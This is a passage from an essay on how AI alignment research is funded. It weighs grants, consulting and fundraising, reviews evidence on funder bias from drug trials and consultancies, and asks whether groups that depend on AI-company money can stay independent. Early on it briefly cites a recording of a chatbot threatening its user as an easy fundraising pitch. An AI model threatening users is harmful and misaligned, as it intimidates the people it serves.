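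Another worry is that donors follow fashion. A field that raises money while AI is in the news may lose it when attention moves elsewhere, and this can happen quietly, as with the Navigation Fund's missing $20 million a year. Fundraisers also have a reason to offer whatever is easiest to explain, such as a recording of a chatbot threatening its user rather than a theorem about agents. Advisers can also start fashions. Longview says it helped to catalyse digital sentience, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences, as a field in 2025.

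Advisers reply that a well-taught donor is more likely to keep giving. Someone who has spent eight sessions on a subject has reasons for funding it that don't depend on news coverage, and can commit for several years, as Beckers did with his €50 million for GTR. This is plausible, and advisers could support it by publishing how many of their donors still give to the same field after three years.

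Field-building may also take talented people away from research. The invented fundraiser adds $500,000 a year for a salary of $200,000. The same person would do more good as a researcher only if their work was worth more than what $500,000 of grants would fund. Few people could meet that standard if the grants were easy to make. But grantmakers were already short of time in autumn 2026, so some of the extra money would have waited or gone to weaker projects. If only half of it reached good work, the researcher would have to match $250,000 of grants, which is much easier.

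Fundraisers need not be researchers. Natalie Cargill, who founded Longview, was a barrister, and Zhang came from finance. Assessing proposals, however, does take people away from research. Aidan O'Gara, one of Longview's two AI grantmakers in 2025, had worked at GovAI, Epoch and the Center for AI Safety, and Lightcone's evaluators include senior staff from MIRI and Epoch. Because evaluators work part-time, little research time is lost at first. If 15 evaluators each spent 100 hours on a round, they would use 1,500 hours, a little less than one researcher's working year. Lightcone Commons now wants to run a round every month, which at the same number of hours per round would take the time of about ten researchers.

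## Protecting the research from the interests of those who pay

Anyone who pays for research can shape it in three ways. They choose the questions, because researchers mostly work on what someone will fund. They can influence the answers by changing a test or holding back a bad result, or just because the researcher doesn't want to disappoint them. They also decide who stays in the field, since people who can't get another grant or contract eventually find other work.

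Funders normally choose which questions to support, and a donor who prefers interpretability to agent foundations has done nothing wrong. Influencing the answers is always a problem, though, because readers can no longer trust the research. A contract that guarantees researchers the right to publish protects their findings, but it can't help with questions that no one funds.

### The evidence from drug trials

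Most of the measured evidence comes from medicine. Reports of clinical trials usually declare who paid, and trials within one area are often similar enough to pool. *Epistemic Corruption* explains that researchers can therefore study funding almost as if it were a treatment, by comparing trials with and without industry money.

The main review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers drugs and medical devices. It pooled 75 papers published up to 2015. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials. A risk ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

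| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it. The last row suggests that some of the influence comes after the data are in, when someone writes a conclusion more favourable than the results.

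Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, as calling this "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review itself rated the evidence as only moderate quality for the efficacy results and low quality for the conclusions. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials they expect to favor their products, which would raise the ratio even if every trial were conducted honestly.

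The reviewers found no sign that sponsored studies were less rigorous by the usual standards. The sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But a company could test its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug in an otherwise well-run trial, and someone using a checklist of good methods would miss the problem.

The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven earlier studies of surgical fields. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six didn't. Most of the eleven hadn't searched for trials systematically.

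*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding source and positive conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres. But 80% of the industry-funded trials (32 of 40) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 64% of those with other funding (7 of 11), a ratio of about 1.26, which is close to Cochrane's figures. With only eleven trials in the comparison group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

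### How far this carries over to AI

The closest match in AI is a company that pays outsiders to test its model. The company has a product to sell, and the evaluator has even more discretion than someone running a drug trial. The evaluator chooses the prompts, the number of attempts, and how hard to push the model before concluding that it can't do something dangerous. I expect the bias to be in the same direction, but we can't estimate its size from the drug figures.

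The drug studies apply much less closely to a foundation that pays a theorist, because the foundation usually has no product whose sales depend on the theorem. It may still favour one theory of the risk, and a researcher who depends on its money may hesitate to say that the theory is wrong. The drug studies don't measure this kind of influence. They also cover only trials that were run, so they leave out the questions nobody funded and the researchers who left.

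### How funders judge governance proposals

Grants mainly affect which questions researchers ask and who stays in the field. The most detailed complaint about how funders use this power comes from the director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that had stopped operating by June 2025. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic had all declined to fund it.

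The director argued that these funders judge AI governance proposals by intuition. He looked up the staff of their AI safety teams and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. On the grantmaking teams, he estimated that about four people had research backgrounds for every one with a political background. He suspected that grantmakers preferred the kind of work they understood.

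He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Applicants knew in advance how they would be scored. For example, they could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored what couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the totals.

The rejections CAIP received were much vaguer. Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political aptitude and thought its lobbying record wasn't strong enough, but gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview said it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The LTFF sent a standard letter, and one SFF evaluator said he had mostly deferred to people in Washington.

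Funders did have some written criteria, contrary to the claim that they had none. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, although it weighed them "holistically". LTFF managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and at one point required an average above 2.9, but applicants had no way to know what earned a high score.

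In reply, one grantmaker worried that groups would chase the targets. For example, an advocacy group scored on its meetings with Congress could book hundreds of useless ones. An LTFF manager said that the fund deliberately used people with different principles, and that he didn't think any functional fund had formal criteria. The homelessness competitions are a counterexample to his claim about criteria. Another manager once liked the idea of scoring projects in "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

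The director answered that a rubric can score the quality of meetings as well as their number, and that grantmakers could overrule the total score if they wrote down why. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could afford to spend about $600,000 a year on this, or 5% of a normal overhead budget for $100 million of governance grants.

He has an obvious interest in the matter, but he published the main rejection emails, so readers can judge for themselves how vague they are. His remedy is less convincing than his complaint because, unlike apartments, the catastrophes that a policy paper prevented can't be counted. A rubric that awarded points for publications would make the preference for research part of the rules.

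Grantmakers could avoid most of these objections with a smaller reform, in which they write a sentence or two on each published criterion and send these notes to the applicant. If this took an hour for each of SFF's roughly 200 applications in 2026, each of its twelve evaluators would spend about 17 hours on it. That is a burden when grantmakers are short of time, but the notes would let applicants correct mistakes and help them decide whether to apply again.

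Funders can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their research, as SFF did when it withdrew John Wentworth's grant over his public statements. SFF's organisers also consulted an outside panel on disputed grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* names four of the panel's nine members: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. FAR AI has itself received SFF money. The panel's advice may be well informed and wasn't binding, but applicants can't know whether a competitor, or one of the five unnamed members, advised against them.

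### Wentworth's case against public money

Wentworth thinks that large amounts of government money could damage alignment research even if officials never interfered with the results. In the discussion under his 2023 post on funding, he said he would rather have no funding than public funding.

He gave the earlier warning that $100 billion a year would fill the field with projects that were about alignment only in name. He argues that the politicians deciding how to spend the money can't judge the research, so they either do what is politically convenient or defer to whoever the field regards as experts.

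According to Wentworth, the typical researcher then decides which work succeeds, because typical researchers review, cite and recommend it. In psychology, his example, the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies, but the typical one didn't, and studies that later failed to replicate became famous. In alignment, good researchers could still work, but they would struggle to find each other.

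He also noted that cancer drugs pass clinical trials less often than other drugs, and found it plausible that cutting cancer funding to a tenth would leave the useful output roughly unchanged. Pass rates are weak evidence for this, because cancer may be harder to treat, and he acknowledged that a failed trial doesn't make the research behind it useless.

He was opposed partly because of a separate worry that public money would speed up AI capabilities. Apart from that worry, he was confident only that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than you would expect from the budget, and he was unsure whether it would be negative.

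Commenters criticised the argument on several grounds. One said that the problem he described comes from the amount of money and the difficulty of the subject, whoever pays. The commenter said alignment was then a smaller field than linguistics, so it was far from having too many people. The commenter also thought that private grantmakers, too, relied on superficial markers and rarely examined technical details closely, so spreading money widely, as the SERI MATS training programme did, might be little worse than choosing carefully.

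Another argument was that universities support plenty of specialised work that politicians don't understand. France pays for many permanent academic posts from public funds, and its mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. A critic of this comparison pointed out that mathematicians can check a proof. An alignment paper can contain a valid proof that has nothing to do with real AI systems, and relevance is much harder to check than validity.

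Wentworth argued that the dangers people can easily see coming least need research, in response to the claim that experimental work is safer because it gives quick feedback. If funders reward work that gives quick feedback, the field may neglect the failures that could kill people.

I think Wentworth is right that a large influx of money can lower a field's standards, but his argument depends more on who judges the proposals than on whether the money is public. The £27 million in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is nearly 3,000 times smaller than the $100 billion in the discussion, and the institute has its own alignment researchers. Wentworth trusted private funders more because they understood the problem, but they now plan to give well over $1 billion a year and have too few people to assess the grants, so his warning applies to them too.

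### Consultants who want to be hired again

Research on management consultants describes in some detail how a client's interests influence the advice. It is mostly qualitative, so it has no figures comparable to Cochrane's ratios.

*Wizards, pretenders, or unaccountable curators* (Hanrieder and Eckl, 2023) draws on interviews about consulting firms at the World Health Organization (WHO) and describes the consultants as curators who filter the evidence and voices that go into a reform. When the Gates Foundation paid McKinsey to help redesign Roll Back Malaria, a partnership hosted by the WHO, the consultants interviewed many interested parties but left out WHO staff and the countries where malaria is endemic. They looked to companies such as Uber and Alibaba as models. Their proposal became the blueprint for a 2015 reform that ended the system of seats for groups such as affected countries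 and NGOs.

This mattered even though nobody had to falsify anything. An AI consultant can have the same effect with a technically correct memo. If a think tank asks whether three named methods would get round its compute threshold, the consultant may correctly answer no for all three even though a fourth method would work. The consultant should at least be free to mention the fourth.

Repeat business makes that harder. *EA needs consultancies* argues for consultancies partly because firms do better work when they need clients to return. The University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector* describes the opposite effect. Firms mostly reward consultants for selling, clients often don't want anyone to challenge them, and the work is hard to evaluate. A consultant who earns 60% of their income from one think tank has a strong reason not to say that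 the bill it most favours is useless.

Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the client can recognise a bad answer. Clients who can't could pay a second consultant to look for errors. Two days of checking at $1,200 a day would add $2,400, or 13%, to the cost of an $18,000 memo. The Bristol researchers suggest procurement rules that limit repeat business, but in technical work clients would also lose the background knowledge that makes a returning consultant useful.

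Confidentiality hides these problems from everyone else. According to the University of Bristol, clients and consultants both benefit from secrecy, which they can call commercial confidentiality. At the WHO, interviewees recognised consultants' slides even though they carried no logo, but outsiders often couldn't tell who had written what. When donors paid for the consultants, the WHO scrutinised the work less. Its usual conflict-of-interest rules also didn't apply, because it classed the arrangement as procurement.

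Donors in AI sometimes pay for work that a regulator will use. Founders Pledge, for example, made grants for evaluations intended for the EU's AI Office. It named the recipients and the amounts, which is better than the WHO cases. Readers of such an evaluation should also be able to find out who chose the tests.

### Can groups that live on Anthropic money criticise Anthropic?

Much of the new money for AI safety may come from Anthropic shareholders. Some of the groups seeking that money assess Anthropic's models or lobby for laws that would bind the company. One critic argued in early 2026 that such groups will lose the ability to say the company should be constrained, even if everyone involved is sincere.

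The argument is that employees of the same company share colleagues, information and a financial interest in its success, and many will take advice from the same people. If they mostly fund groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans, those groups will grow and the others will shrink, even if no one threatens a researcher. A reader of the essay added that the selection begins earlier, when the company hires people who already believe in its approach.

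The critic compared this with a drug company that funds the institute evaluating its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the funding makes the institute less able to report bad results, and nobody will notice this until a drug doesn't work.

The comparison is imperfect because the donors are individuals. An employee who sells their shares and gives away the cash no longer profits if Anthropic does well, although they may still admire the company and have friends there. The financial interest is strongest while donors hold most of their shares, as the co-founders must for the first year after the listing. Employees also disagree with each other, and some may be happy to fund their employer's critics.

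Other money is available too. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Jaan Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches, which a company trying to avoid outside control would be unlikely to want. The critic mentioned governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur as further sources that might reduce the problem.

However, The Next Web points out that the money from founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all comes from the same few AI companies. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two most likely channels for the new wealth. Berger told him that with AI companies "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

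The critic proposed ways to test the claim. If it is right, within five years money from Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI developers should grow more slowly than other groups. The claim is wrong if non-industry sources supply over half the money and the field's findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

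Slow growth alone wouldn't prove the claim, though, because donors who chose to work at an AI company may think a campaign to halt AI is a bad idea and would refuse to fund it even if they owned no shares. A better test, modeled on the drug studies, would compare what evaluators with and without Anthropic-derived money publish about Anthropic's models and its rivals' models. Until someone does this, the claim is a plausible warning about incentives, with no direct evidence that a group has softened its findings.

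SecureBio has a similar problem with a different company. It accepted a grant from the OpenAI Foundation for its division that detects biological threats, while its AI division evaluates models from OpenAI and others. The foundation's endowment is a stake in OpenAI of about a quarter, and the two have almost identical boards. The grant gives the foundation no formal control over what SecureBio says about any model, and the foundation asked to review SecureBio's policies to check that they were robust enough. But everyone at SecureBio knows that a harsh evaluation could put the next grant at risk.

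### Safeguards and their gaps

A research group with several funders can keep working if one withdraws. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives some evidence from medicine for having several funders. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry money and in 80%, still a large share, of those with mixed funding. The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with industry money alone (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4). Companies may have paid alone for the trials they were surest about, so mixed funding may not explain the whole difference.

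The number of donors matters less than whether they share an interest. If a group gets 20% of its budget from each of five donors, and three of them hold large stakes in Anthropic, one report critical of Anthropic could cost it 60% of its income. To know how exposed it is, a group should add up its income by where the money originally came from.

**Publication rights.** Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) described a case in which researchers lacked the right to publish freely. A researcher in San Francisco found that a generic thyroid drug was equivalent to the branded version. A respected journal was about to publish the paper when an agreement giving the sponsor final approval stopped it, and it came out only later. The University of California now bans contracts that let a funder control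 publication.

Independent AI consultants have no university to refuse such a contract for them, so they have to refuse it themselves. Even with a perfect clause, the client can choose a narrow question and hire someone more agreeable next time.

**Disclosure** is the most popular safeguard and probably the most overrated. Sunita Sah, who studies its psychology, told the workshop that readers ignore a declared conflict or discount the findings inconsistently, because they don't know how much bias to correct for. Busy readers may even take the disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the author more. Some authors feel that declaring a conflict is enough to deal with it.

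Her research found that disclosure reduced bias in medical settings, where the norm is to put patients first, but increased it in financial ones, where people expect advisers to put their own interests first. Disclosure works best when people refuse conflicted money so that they have nothing to declare.

Funding disclosures also tend to omit what the funder did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the paper. As well as naming its funder, an AI evaluation should say who chose the tests, who saw the draft and who could have stopped publication.

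**Hiding the donor's identity.** If researchers don't know who funds them, they can't try to please the funder. One hospital set up a central fund for industry money, but told grant recipients who had paid and made them write thank-you notes. Bero worked at two institutions that tried to pool company money, but the companies withdrew both times, presumably because they would get neither recognition nor influence. Philanthropists might be more willing to give on these terms, but AI alignment has so few large donors that researchers could often guess who had paid.

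Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This removes the most direct conflicts of interest, but it also turns away what may become the field's largest source of new money. As the bulletin describes it, the rule concerns who donors work for. An outside investor can own more of an AI company than most of its employees do, so a fund that wanted to exclude such investors would have to ask donors about their holdings. Astralis's grantees may also take money from AI employees elsewhere.

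Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Since October 2026, its standard practice has been to donate any resulting shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets. This is meant to keep its AI policy grants independent of companies that the policies would affect. Coefficient Giving says it will keep no financial interest in the companies it invests in, though it may choose other recipients for the shares in future. AMF says Coefficient Giving expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

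This is a strong safeguard against the obvious conflict, but AMF is already one of Coefficient's main grantees. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million of a $276 million grant for AMF's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Suppose Coefficient planned to give AMF another $200 million, and the donated shares turned out to be worth $100 million. If Coefficient cut its grant to $100 million, it would be as well off as if it had kept the shares and sold them. If it paid the full $200 million anyway, it would have no financial interest in the shares' value. Coefficient could remove the doubt by fixing its grants to AMF before anyone knows what the shares are worth.

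## Comparing the routes on one budget

The researcher in the earlier example needs $120,000 a year and has 220 working days. Consulting at $1,200 a day, with half a day of unpaid work for each billed day, would leave 70 days for research. If applying for a one-year grant of $120,000 took 20 days, a successful application would leave 200 days for research. All of these figures are invented, but readers can check them against published pay and fees to see whether they are realistic.

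### The break-even chance

Let p be the chance that the application succeeds, G the research days after a success, F the research days after a refusal, and C the research days from consulting without applying. Applying gives more research on average when:

p × G + (1 − p) × F > C

Solving for p gives:

p > (C − F) ÷ (G − F)

In the worst case, the researcher has no clients when the refusal arrives, takes an ordinary job and does no research that year. F is then zero, and applying is better only if the chance of success exceeds 70 ÷ 200, or 35%.

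A refused applicant who can turn to clients straight away loses only the 20 days spent on the application and still has 50 days for research. The break-even chance falls to 20 ÷ 150, or about 13%. Many people would fall between these cases, because finding clients takes time. With 25 research days after a refusal, the break-even chance is 26%.

A researcher with clients waiting can estimate the break-even acceptance rate by dividing the days spent applying by the days of client work that the grant would replace. The Long-Term Future Fund's last published acceptance rate of 19% is above the 13% threshold, but the roughly 6% rate in recent open rounds is below it. However, 20 days is a lot of time for one application when some forms take less than an hour. Five four-day applications, each with an independent 6% chance, would give the researcher about a 27% chance of at least one success. The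 true figure would be lower because some funders share evaluators.

### Changing the rate, the grant and the wait

Better-paid consultants need better odds to make an application worthwhile, because they give up more research time by applying. Longer grants lower the odds needed, since one application replaces more client work. The figures in the table are for a 20-day application, as before, and a grant that pays $10,000 a month.

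| Day rate | Days of client work needed a year | Break-even with no research after a refusal, 12-month grant | Break-even with clients after a refusal, 6-month grant | The same, 12-month grant | The same, 24-month grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 150 | 35% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| $1,600 | 113 | 54% | 36% | 18% | 9% |
| $2,000 | 90 | 65% | 44% | 22% | 11% |

Below $900 a day, a refused applicant could not earn $120,000 in the 200 days that remain.

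A slow decision matters less than it first appears if the researcher works for clients while waiting. If the money takes five months to arrive, a 12-month grant covers seven months of this year and five of the next. The break-even chance at $1,200 a day then rises from 13% to 23% if only this year is counted, but stays at 13% if all twelve funded months are.

Waiting for a grant decision without clients is much riskier. A researcher who lives on savings for five months and then gets a refusal has about 128 working days left in the year and can earn at most $103,000 in that time at $1,200 a day. Funders also miss their own deadlines, as Schmidt Sciences did with two AI safety calls due for decision in summer 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

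### Real salaries and fees

An income of $120,000 is realistic for this kind of work, though low for an experienced researcher. Bergal and colleagues list a 12-month stipend of that amount among the grants for March 2023. The fund often aimed to pay about 70% of what the person could earn in industry, and $120,000 is 70% of about $171,000. One of its managers thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. On that view, the researcher in this example is about as well off as an employee earning $86,000 to $100,000.

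Apollo Research's *Evals Demonstration Engineer (Contract)*, a 2025 job advertisement, offers £7,500 a month, or about $120,000 a year, plus private medical insurance. Senior researchers can earn far more. METR advertised $158,000 to $276,000 in 2025, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed $250,000 to $450,000 in 2026. Even at $2,000 a day, a consultant who wanted to earn $250,000 a year would have only about 32 days left for research.

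The day rate is also plausible. One supplier's *Standard Rate Card* (2026) on the British government's marketplace ranges from £300 a day for junior staff to £1,100 for the most senior, or about $400 to $1,470. Another supplier's *Services Rate Card* (2026) lists AI consultancy at £2,000, about $2,680. These are advertised prices, and they have to cover a firm's office and sales staff. Commercial rates can be much higher. PromptQL, which builds AI agents for businesses, paid its engineers $900 an hour to work as consultants, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate the researcher could earn $120,000 in 17 eight-hour days, but the work involves getting language models to analyse a company's internal data.

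Finding enough work may be harder than getting the rate. The Council of Europe's *Act of Engagement*, a 2026 tender for a study of AI in policing, courts and border control, sets maximum fees totalling €8,001 for an outline, a draft and a final version. That covers roughly eight days at $1,200 a day, and the study has to map the existing standards in all three fields and compare options for new ones. The researcher would need about 13 such contracts a year. The client also takes the rights to the text, so the researcher would need permission to reuse it.

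Hourly work pays less than consulting but needs little selling. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offers $100 an hour before bonuses for completing tasks that METR uses to compare people with AI models. With no unpaid work, earning $800 for an eight-hour day would leave the same 70 research days as consulting at $1,200. But METR wanted only short-term help, so nobody could plan a year around it. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, offers $70 to $120 an hour in *Safety Expert*. This work may give steadier income but could involve making frontier models more capable.

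Contractors who sell almost all their time can manage on lower rates. In Trinity College Dublin's *'Age is an advantage'*, a survey of Irish contractors, the average day rate in 2026 was €556 and average yearly earnings were €118,177. Dividing the earnings by the day rate gives about 213 paid days a year, which would leave the invented researcher with a week for research.

### What the sums leave out

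The calculation treats every research day as equally valuable. If days scattered between clients are worth only half as much as unbroken ones, the 70 days from consulting count as 35, and the 50 after a refusal count as 25. The break-even chance then falls from 13% to about 6%. For someone working on a long proof, this adjustment could matter more than any change in the day rate.

Evidence on the value of long grants is mixed. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US professors about hypothetical grants of random size and length. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have it last another year, and realistic changes in size or length had little effect on how they planned to work. But many professors keep a salary when a grant ends. An independent researcher who needs the grant to pay rent would probably give up more for the extra year.

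Myers and Tham also describe an earlier study of leading biomedical scientists. Some had grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which were larger, longer and less restrictive than those from the US National Institutes of Health. These scientists produced more high-impact papers than those funded by the National Institutes of Health, but also more low-impact ones, and they changed research direction more often. Because the grants differed in all three ways, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effects of size and freedom.

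Consulting may teach the researcher something that improves later research. Apollo hired someone to build at least five demonstrations for meetings with policymakers and find out which ones the policymakers understood. A researcher who evaluates models could learn a lot from this work. A theorist advising on compute thresholds would probably learn much less that was useful for their proofs. If a researcher learned as much from each billed day as from half a day of research, the break-even chance would rise from 13% to 20%.

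Unpaid work can bring the same benefit. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asks members to attend meetings systematically and comment on documents, but pays only for particular tasks. Ten unpaid days would cut the consultant's research from 70 days to 60, but might introduce them to future clients. Candidates must also declare their consulting from the previous five years, so a researcher should consider how a contract with an AI company would look in that declaration.

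Averages also don't show how uncertain the income is. With a 20% chance of success and clients to fall back on, applying for a grant gives an average of 80 research days, against 70 from consulting alone. But the other 80% of the time, the applicant ends the year with only 50, so a cautious researcher could reasonably choose consulting alone.

Consulting income can also fall. In IPSE's *Freelancer Confidence Index Q2 2024* (2024), a survey of British freelancers, the average day rate fell from £547 to £457 in a single quarter, while time without work rose from 2.2 to 3.5 weeks. If the invented researcher's rate fell by the same proportion, their research time would drop from 70 days to about 40. Rates can also be slow to recover. About three quarters of the self-employed had been unable to raise their rates in the past year, according to IPSE's *Why 2026 cannot come soon enough for the self-employed*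 (2025).

A grant offers more security while it lasts, but not necessarily enough to make people bold. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not other professors. A researcher who must win a renewal in ten months may choose a safe project even if the funder would have accepted an unusual one.

### A group of five

Suppose five such researchers work together and need $600,000 a year. Applying for grants becomes much more attractive, because one person can write the proposal while the other four continue their research. The application might take longer than an individual's, but nowhere near five times as long. A group can also apply to funders that don't pay individuals, such as Mercor's new $5 million safety fund, which makes awards only to institutions like universities, nonprofits and small start-ups.

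The group could instead fund itself through consulting. One member would spend nearly all their time finding clients and handling contracts, and may stop being a researcher altogether. The other four would spend more than half their time on client work, but they would still have longer unbroken stretches for research than five separate freelancers, since they could take turns working for clients.

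A refusal or a lost contract now threatens five salaries. Suppose the largest payer provides $360,000 of the group's $600,000 annual budget, and the group has six months of spending, $300,000, in reserve. If that payer leaves, the reserve covers the gap for ten months. A main-round grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund can take eight months to arrive, so the group would have to apply almost immediately. If the largest payer provided only $180,000, the same reserve would cover the gap for 20 months.

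One very large contract could make the danger worse. *Gen AI Safety, Rapid Research Lab*, a British government contract, was worth £1.5 million before tax for the four months from December 2024 to March 2025, more than three times the group's yearly budget. The group's five people would probably have to hire or subcontract to do that much work, and they would have no assurance of another contract when it ended.

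A part-time fundraiser could bring in other donors. This would add $100,000 a year to the group's costs, half as much as the full-time fundraiser described earlier. If the fundraiser raised $400,000, the group would have $300,000 more to spend. But if only a quarter of the $400,000 was new to the field, the field as a whole would gain nothing after the fundraiser's cost, even though the hire was worthwhile for the group.

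The first gift may also take more than a year to arrive. The group should probably apply first for general support from two funders whose money comes from different donors, and take a contract only if it pays for research the group would want to do anyway. Hiring the fundraiser makes sense once the group has enough in reserve to pay for a year without gifts, or sooner if the fundraiser already knows donors who have never supported alignment.

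### Choosing which route comes first

The table shows the routes as of autumn 2026. The fundraising column applies to someone who raises money for the whole field and doesn't need the first gift to cover living expenses.

| | Grants | Technical consulting | Dedicated fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two weeks to eight months | Weeks with a known client, often months with a new one | Months or years before the first large gift |
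| Security | Steady until the grant ends, with no promise of renewal | Uneven, but several clients rarely leave together | Poor at first, better with many independent donors |
| Freedom of subject | High once a funder accepts the topic | Low on billed days, complete on the others | Depends on what donors can be persuaded to support |
| Additional money for the field | Little from existing AI safety donors, more from governments | New money from governments and companies, little from nonprofits with the same donors | Potentially the most, but hard to measure |
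| Typical failure | Refusal, or a gap before the next grant | Selling and client work use up the research time | Donors would have given anyway, or never pay |

Most individual researchers should try grants first if a funder supports their subject and their chance of success is above their break-even point. This applies especially to theorists, who gain the most from unbroken time. Applicants should line up a possible client before the decision arrives, because doing so lowers the break-even chance from 35% to 13%.

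Consulting should come first for a researcher who already has a client willing to pay $1,600 or more a day, particularly if funders dislike their subject or the client's questions overlap with their research. It is also a sensible way to cover living costs during a long wait for a grant. Someone with no clients, no publications that a client would recognise and a good chance of a grant has little reason to start with consulting.

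Fundraising should come first for someone who can reach wealthy people outside the field's existing circle and doesn't need to do the research personally. They also need grantmakers with time to direct the money. A researcher who needs $120,000 this year should leave fundraising to someone else.
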